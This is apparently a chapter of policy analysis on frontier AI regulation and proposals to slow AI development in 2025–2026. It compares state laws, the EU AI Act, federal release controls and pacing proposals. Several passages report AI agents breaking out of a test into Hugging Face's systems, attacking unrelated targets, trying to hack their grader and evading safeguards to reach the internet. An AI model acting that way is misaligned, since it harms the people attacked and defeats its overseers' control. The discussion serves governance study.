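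Amodei's answer to the dilemma is to start with disclosure and add binding tests later, which requires governments to notice and act in time. In June 2026 he worried that their first steps were at least a year behind the technology. Legislators could reduce that delay by agreeing in advance on what would trigger a stricter rule, such as a model matching expert virologists on a particular test, but this works only for dangers that someone can measure.

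### Rules that favour the largest companies

Complying with a complicated rule costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If it costs $20 million a year, another invented number, that is 4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.04 percent for one that earns $50 billion. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that keep out competitors. The usual remedy is to exempt small companies, which is reasonable if only large ones can build the dangerous models.

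Industry influence over a rule can also weaken it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's law lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that an early version of New York's law required outside evaluations but the signed text did not. California's legislators added a similar requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Companies ended up with lighter duties in both states, so the two laws give little support to the theory that large companies use safety rules to shut out small ones.

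Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, is sceptical of AI regulation in general but supports narrow laws to prevent catastrophes. He is puzzled by writers who say they want such laws but oppose every one that legislators propose. Anyone can find a fault in a real bill, so the useful comparison is with what would happen if it did not pass.

### Disclosure laws in three states

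California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds that the three laws share a template. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. None of the laws lets a state block a model's release.

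*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the details of the laws. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. In California and Illinois, a "catastrophic risk" means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. New York's figure is 100 people. The incident also has to involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Such disasters are far smaller than those economists and philosophers usually have in mind, which makes them useful as early warnings.

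| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year | Not required |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is more |

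These laws cause almost no delay because a company can publish its report on the day it releases the model. In the testing example, a rule that causes no delay is worthwhile even if it catches very few dangerous releases. The weak point is the penalty for breaking the laws. A $1 million fine equals about 18 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, so it would hardly affect even the smallest developer that the main duties cover. Bad publicity and lawsuits may be stronger deterrents.

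California also requires large developers to report on models they don't release. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the National Law Review. This provides some of the information Kokotajlo wanted, though the summaries go to the state's emergency office, not the public.

Illinois requires the most checking. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor to report every departure from the law, and the developer must publish the report with sensitive details removed. An auditor can tell whether a company kept its promises, but those promises may be too weak.

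### Evidence from California's first year

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws already in force. Some companies have done the paperwork. Anthropic, for example, published the plan that the law requires. It is harder to tell whether companies follow their plans. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The complaint says OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but didn't do so for its Astra models. This is an accusation, not a finding, but the Midas Project could make it only because OpenAI had to put its commitments in writing.

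The law did worse with the first big incident. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't apply when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake. The law's definition of an incident is probably part of the reason. Loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or gets hurt, and this break-in injured nobody. Legislators had guessed wrongly about what an early warning would look like, which is the kind of mistake that critics of regulation expect when lawmakers have limited knowledge.

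The mistake may be fairly easy to fix. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). He can therefore investigate an AI company even where SB 53 has a gap. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

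### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the EU can also designate smaller models it considers dangerous. According to CSIS, the risks covered by the Act include large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights, as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers have to test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

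The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The first year therefore tested developers' willingness to comply more than the Commission's enforcement. Most leading American developers signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, though Meta refused. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which no American state gave itself the power to do.

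The duty to report incidents has a weakness like California's. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty depends on an unclear definition of "serious incident". The Act's wording requires actual harm, so a model's escape from a test might not count if it damaged nothing. The institute recommends a broader reading of the definition and better incentives to report voluntarily, as pilots do to NASA.

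### Attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration wants one light federal standard in place of state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order asking his advisers to work with Congress on a uniform law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The order also set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. A president can't cancel a state law alone, and Illinois passed its law anyway. Anthropic says Congress should not block state laws unless it passes a rigorous law of its own, according to *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

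A single law would save companies some work. For example, they now face two different deadlines for reporting the same incident, and other states may add more. But a company can meet both deadlines by following the shorter one, and most of the three laws' requirements are similar. Repealing the laws without a replacement would save little time and would remove the information they provide.

Supporters of cancellation often argue that the United States has to beat China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief that a country becomes safer by dropping safety rules to lead in AI the "Regulation Sacrifice", and replies that a race without rules endangers everyone in it. If a rule delayed releases by a year, a country might lose its lead, and that danger would have to be weighed against the danger of an unregulated race. Publishing a safety plan takes a company far less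 than a year.

### Release controls without a statute

The federal government took a much larger step on 2 June 2026. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) created a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. This part of the order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

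Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the danger. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. The order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and officials were worried about China's access, according to the consultancy RANE (2026).

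Anthropic had looked at what it believed was the same jailbreak, which was asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find them too, and that recalling models for such a reason would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. This is the company's own account, and the government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

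On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news". On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI got permission for a broad launch in early July. By then, according to Constantin (2026), the White House was deciding which companies could use new models.

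The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step does and Congress never voted for one. It adds that no developer could treat a government request as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. People on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence.

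Just Security, a law and policy journal, had argued that courts would quickly stop a permit system that had no statute behind it. But courts can't rule first if a company complies within hours, as Anthropic did. Export controls also have a basis in law, so the government might have won in court. The argument that this was licensing is strongest as a description of how companies behaved.

The government reportedly finished the rules for its voluntary scheme in August but kept them secret. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that large companies had seen the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still couldn't say which models the rules covered. The Center for American Progress notes that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model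 and refuse it to the other. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with disclosure and a right to go to court.

Tabarrok's predictions did fairly well here. National security officials took control, worried about a foreign rival, and gave large companies an advantage. The scheme tests for hacking ability but doesn't cover loss of control, the danger that most worries safety researchers. The controls also took Mythos 5 away from its vetted users, some of whom were repairing software. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such moves could help Chinese competitors. The state laws fit his theory less well, since legislators passed them to prevent disasters that haven't happened and no organised group obviously profits from them.

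### Amodei's proposal

Amodei, who compares frontier models to airliners, proposed a law in June 2026 that would require a qualified third party to test every model above a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only if the risks in these four areas were unacceptable.

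A longer document from Anthropic (2026) gives the details of the rule. The rule would cover developers whose models need more than 10^25 operations and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would examine its best models and publish an opinion of its risk reports. The government could rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random, to stop companies choosing lenient ones. An agency could then fine a developer, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, the document suggests making the agency go to court, or allowing it to act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk.

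That last safeguard would have prevented an order like the one of 12 June, but it makes almost everything depend on the evaluators. Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly finds that most of what such a system needs has yet to be built. It examines a rival plan from OpenAI, under which the evaluator couldn't block a release.

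The tests would probably work better for some of the four dangers than for others. Outside experts confirmed most of the software flaws that Mythos Preview found, so they can measure hacking ability quite well. But Anthropic's usual checks did not reveal that Mythos 5 would attack real companies. A 60 percent success rate may be realistic for hacking but far too optimistic for loss of control.

Critics say that the proposal serves Anthropic's interests. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and the Architecture of AI Gatekeeping* (The Monexus, 2026) reports that they see a "regulatory-capture playbook" in a chief executive who lobbies for an agency like the FDA while his company sells one of the leading models. Anthropic already does much of what the rules would require, so it would have less to change than some competitors. But the thresholds exempt small companies, and the rules would bind Anthropic too.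 On the day the government withdrew two of Anthropic's models, the company also repeated its support for a power to block releases.

Knowing why a company proposed a rule won't tell you whether the rule would work, but it can help you decide which details to check. Anthropic's proposal would give companies 15 days to report an incident, five times as long as New York and Illinois allow. It also counts loss of control as an incident only if somebody dies or gets hurt. That definition would apparently have excluded the break-ins during Anthropic's own tests, which the company hadn't yet discovered when it published the proposal. A legislator could tighten both provisions and accept the rest.

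Amodei wants the opposite change for medicines. He expects AI to produce many more good drugs than regulators can handle, and a drug now takes seven or eight years to get through the process. He suggests that agencies prepare to accept AI predictions of a drug's toxicity in place of some animal tests, and computer-generated comparison groups in place of some patients, once these methods prove reliable. Faster approval could also help against engineered pandemics. In the testing example, a three-month wait did harm because vaccines arrived later. If those vaccines then spend seven years in trials and review, shortening that process by three months would make up for the whole delay without releasing an untested model any sooner.

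## Assess a proposal to slow AI development

In the models of how long to wait, someone could choose a launch date for the whole world. A real slowdown binds only the developers who agree to it or whom a government can compel, and it makes AI safer only if people use the time well. Critics raised both problems when campaigners called for a pause in 2023, and the 2026 proposals are meant to solve them.

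### The 2023 call for a pause

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, wanted companies and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies wouldn't stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July. Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

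Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says slowing AI development made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the delay well. The models of that time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them to learn how to control later ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

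The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a similar point in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) and described other ways a pause could make things worse.

One problem with a pause, which Bostrom also lists, is that computing power would build up. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run quadruples every year. After a six-month pause, the first new model could use twice as much as the last one, and after a two-year pause, sixteen times as much. Society would get no practice with the models in between. But the jump would only take AI to where it would have been without the pause, so it wouldn't make any danger arrive sooner. Governments could also lift the limit in steps. And chip makers might make fewer chips if nobody could use them for training, which would make the jump smaller.

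Less careful rivals might also catch up. Belrose doubted that a realistic pause would include every country and expected research to move to places with weaker rules. The seriousness of this risk depends on how far ahead the leaders are and how much their rivals rely on them, as discussed later in this section.

Finally, the work might move into secret laboratories or projects that companies don't announce. This is a strong objection to a rule that covers only released models, since companies already use powerful models internally. It is weaker against a rule that covers training and internal use and gives inspectors access to both.

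Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, had already answered the more general claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists many that people have held back, including human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos, releasing genes designed to spread through wild populations, and cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. She also argued that racing makes sense only if the winner benefits. If the first country to build superintelligence would probably lose control of it, even a selfish government would do better not to race.

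Her list shows that restraint is possible, but not that it is always wise. One example is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators prevented human trials of the vaccine for about thirty years. Most of her examples also had much less money behind them than AI.

The most useful precedent on the list may be the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, which join genes from different organisms. Leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop these experiments until they had assessed the dangers. In February 1975, they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment was. The pause lasted less than a year, had a clear purpose and ended when the biologists had achieved it. But most of the people it covered were academics who depended on public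 grants, so it was much easier to organise than a pause among competing companies would be.

### The AI Futures Project's plans

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project has the United States and China agree first, with strict domestic rules coming later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that starting with US rules may be better. They think the government could make American companies slow down today with hardly any preparation, and offer four ways to do it.

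| Option | What companies would have to do | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving their most capable models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers | That no training takes place |
| Reserved computing power | Use at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research | The shares, and that companies publish the safety work |
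| Older models only | Use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least 9 months ago | Which models do research |
| Risk limit | Keep the risk of existential catastrophe below a set level, for example 1% a month | Outside experts' estimates of the risk |

The proposal would start with the pause because it is the simplest, then adopt either the second or the third option, and end with the risk limit. The second option leaves 5 percent of computing power for everything else, including making models more capable. It also requires companies to publish nearly all their safety research. This avoids arguments about what counts as safety research, because a company that used the reserved 25 percent to get ahead would be giving its discoveries to its competitors. In Gan's model, a similar rule raised the risk if the safety research achieved nothing.

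The risk limit directly targets what people care about, but the example figure is very high. A risk of 1 percent a month comes to about 11 percent a year, roughly a hundred times the yearly hazard rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. The limit also relies on estimates that nobody can check. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse these subjective estimates more easily than a simple rule about computing power.

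### What AI companies' employees and executives want

In their open letter, published in late July 2026, the employees said they want the tools for slowing AI development to exist in case people need them, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

Amodei went further on 12 September and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. This is called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form, AI would design and train the next AI without human guidance. The second reason was the break-in at Hugging Face. A group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds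 of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps.

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished product.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

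Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers use the time to improve alignment, which means making AI do what people intend.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law with five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026) summarises them in *AI*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers could block training as well as releases. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Finally, companies couldn't train or deploy models beyond certain capability levels unless their safety and security had improved to match.

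This is much broader than the law Amodei proposed in June, which was mainly about testing before release. It would cover the models that companies keep to themselves. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

### What Anthropic has bound itself to

Anthropic has delayed the start of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company will use the time to protect the models from theft and improve their alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens who moved earlier. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets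 better at detecting misuse.

Anthropic has also begun to delay using its newest models in its own research. According to Parekh, when the company finishes a model that is ahead of the field, capability researchers have to wait 14 days before using it to help build better ones, though safety researchers can start immediately. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Researchers would still have the previous model during the wait, so they would lose only the new model's improvement over it. To estimate how much this would slow progress, suppose a company trains a better model every 60 days, and each one makes research 10 percent faster than the one before.

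| Wait before a new model may help with research | Reduction in the speed of progress |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 2% |
| 60 days | 9% |
| 90 days | 13% |
| 9 months, as Lifland and colleagues suggest | 35% |

The speedup per model is invented, but the 60 days are realistic. The Chinese AI news service 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic has trained three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. On these numbers, the 14-day wait is mostly useful as practice for a longer one. The six-week delay sets Anthropic back more, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could drop both, since they are voluntary and, as Parekh notes, Amodei calls them experiments.

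### Who agrees, and on what

Several of Amodei's competitors supported his September essay, but they endorsed different things. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects their reactions. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and had earlier suggested giving competitors a week or two to examine each other's new models. Altman said AI should progress rapidly, but more slowly than it could, and OpenAI also promised to let in embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and wants an industry-funded standards body. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but said a handful of companies must not control it.

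By 30 November, Altman had gone further. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. But OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes stop. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet.

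### Objections from both sides

President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's September essay. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. But his administration has accepted some of the measures that a slowdown would need. Amodei says the White House has since recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and may pass a law, though Stanton expects the White House to be unenthusiastic (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

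China may see the plan as a way to keep it behind. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while tightening export controls on AI chips, and the Chinese government has complained for years that those controls are meant to hold back the country's development. But Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist in Beijing, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that urged governments to be prepared to halt the development of AI with worrying abilities. A limit that applied equally to both countries might also appeal to China, because its laboratories could catch up while the American ones waited.

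Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia think companies can pace themselves. Zuckerberg says they already have good reasons to be careful, including heavy liability for harm, and Huang says market forces make new laws unnecessary. Their argument is reasonable for ordinary faults that upset customers, but not for a catastrophe that would cost far more than a company could pay.

Growth advocates have a better objection: people would die during a delay whom AI could have saved. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Researchers could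 plausibly achieve that by using the year well if the danger is anywhere near what Amodei's critics on the safety side believe. No delay could lower the chance of extinction by that much if it is only 0.1 percent to begin with.

Some of those critics think the plan is too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports Amodei's positions on state laws and liability but disputes his belief that careful companies can make the risks very small. Amodei says a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. Mowshowitz replies that it also pulls them into a faster race, and that this harm outweighs the benefit if even the best company's practices are inadequate. Lifland wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible. The dispute is largely about whether known methods, applied carefully, can control AI that is more capable than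 people, because a few extra weeks per model won't be enough if they can't.

### How fast AI is improving

The case for acting now depends partly on Amodei's claim that progress has sped up, which METR tested at his own company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The investigators spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

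The estimate is uncertain. METR's main measure, a score that combines many benchmarks, has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or other companies may tailor their models more closely to benchmarks. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which are easier for AI than much of real research.

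If the central estimate is right, halving the speed of development at Anthropic would only return it to the pace of 2024 and 2025, and a six-week delay would give up as much progress as twelve weeks used to bring. If the true figure is 1.1, the pace has barely changed, and Amodei's first reason for slowing down is much weaker. His second reason, the Hugging Face break-in, doesn't depend on the speed of progress.

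Rules that take effect at a certain level of capability are also hard to apply, because it can be hard to tell when a model has reached that level. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a METR study of public models, finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. Companies may also be slow to notice that they have crossed a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but think those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic did not say until November that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

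### What a speed limit should measure

Regulators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, because it is easy to count, but it is becoming a poor guide. 机器之心 reports that in December, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations.

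The California, New York and Illinois laws use that threshold. Most of the year's Claude models therefore don't count as frontier models under those laws, unless later rounds of training raise the totals. Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. If methods become four times as efficient every year, a developer just under a fixed limit could build a model next year that would have needed four times as much computing power this year.

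OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November. AI companies train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Pachocki would limit how well models do in the first stage, using

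perplexity = e^(average of −ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower number means better predictions. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea but found three problems with it. The first is that perplexity misses everything a model learns in the second stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, had about the same result in pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. A Chinese technology report, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够*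 (凤凰网科技, 2026), reports that GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Companies could also raise a model's perplexity score without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that would predict ordinary text badly because it never uses the letter Z. Kaplan's last concern is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he thinks the danger of misaligned behaviour may be greater. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

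Kaplan would add three measures: how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had already proposed publishing similar information, including how much of its research is done by AI and how it divides its computing power. Using several measures makes cheating harder, but someone then has to decide what happens when the measures conflict. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and would use it as one part of a larger system.

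### How long leaders can wait alone

Leading AI developers can wait only so long before others catch up. Sebastian Raschka, an AI writer, calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model anyone can download is about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

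Suppose the leaders are three months ahead. If they all stop and the followers continue at the leaders' former speed, the followers catch up after three months. If the leaders go at half speed instead, the followers take six months to catch up, and the leaders make three months' progress in that time. Either way, development at the frontier ends up three months later than it would have been, so slowing down rather than stopping spreads the delay over a longer period without increasing it.

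The result changes if followers depend on the leaders. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation, and may steal models and methods too. When American companies slow down, there is less to copy. If the followers' progress from copying slows in proportion, the time gained before they catch up is

time gained = lead ÷ (1 − share of followers' progress that comes from leaders).

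| Share of followers' progress that comes from leaders | 3-month lead | 6.5-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 6.5 months | 12 months |
| Half | 6 months | 13 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarters | 12 months | 26 months | 48 months |

Amodei wants an extra year or two. If the leading developers are three months ahead and slow down alone, they can gain a year only if at least three-quarters of their followers' progress comes from the leaders' work. Nobody has measured that share.

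The table may be too optimistic, because after the leaders stop, followers can keep learning from models that are already public until they have almost caught up. The time gained might therefore be close to the first row even if followers depend heavily on copying. The table may also be too pessimistic, because the three-month gap compares public models, and companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. Keeping those models secret and well protected makes it harder for followers to catch up, so leaders can wait longer. This is a good reason for Anthropic to use some of its delay to improve security.

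The figures also assume that the leading companies act together. A company that waits alone could lose its lead to a domestic competitor, which may be only weeks behind. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead. If several companies must follow the same rule, none of them loses ground to the others, and the relevant lead becomes the larger one over foreign and open-weight developers.

If the leaders stop well short of a dangerous capability, the followers can catch up without disaster, because they will only reach the same fairly safe level. The danger comes if they then continue past that level less carefully. Pausing just before the dangerous level makes better use of the time, since researchers have more capable models to study, but it leaves less room for error in judging where that level is.

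### Checking compliance, and the antitrust suit

Within one country, embedded evaluators could check most of these promises. Banks already have government supervisors working in their offices. METR's investigation shows the value and limits of such access. METR took no payment from Anthropic and reached a conclusion the public couldn't have reached alone. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could at least disclose the removal. A government inspector with a legal right to the evidence, and a duty to keep it secret, would be in a stronger position.

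To check an agreement between countries, inspectors could count chips and measure the electricity that large data centres use. Those measurements wouldn't show what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. McCandlish's disclosure about training compute suggests that checking could be harder still, because if frontier models need less computing power than outsiders thought, a country could hide a forbidden training run in a smaller building. A complete pause is the easiest rule to check because any large training run breaks it. If a rule allows some training, inspectors have to examine what the chips are running.

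Antitrust law is also an obstacle to an agreement among American companies, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers allege the executives' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

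A company can legally slow down by itself, and competitors can generally ask Congress together for a law that binds them all. Private agreements between competitors are legally riskier, such as a promise by three companies to delay their next models. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems sensible, since an exemption for safety could also cover an agreement to keep prices high. The lawsuit is another reason to prefer a public rule over a private agreement. It also weakens Zuckerberg's suggestion that companies can manage on their own, because the law may stop them from coordinating even when each would slow down if the others did.

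### Who, what, what for and until when

| Proposal | Who is bound | What is measured | What the time is for | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Companies that agree, or everyone if governments act | Whether a model is "more powerful than GPT-4", with no test named | Writing safety rules | At least six months pass |
| Reserved computing power (Lifland and colleagues) | American companies | Shares of computing power | Published safety research | Government changes the shares |
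| Amodei's proposed law | Companies at or near the frontier in the United States | Capability, and whether safety has kept up | Alignment, security and outside tests | A wait of 60 to 90 days per model, and proof of matching safety |
| Anthropic's own steps | Anthropic | Its own judgement of its models | Alignment and security | 14 days per model, and January or later for training |
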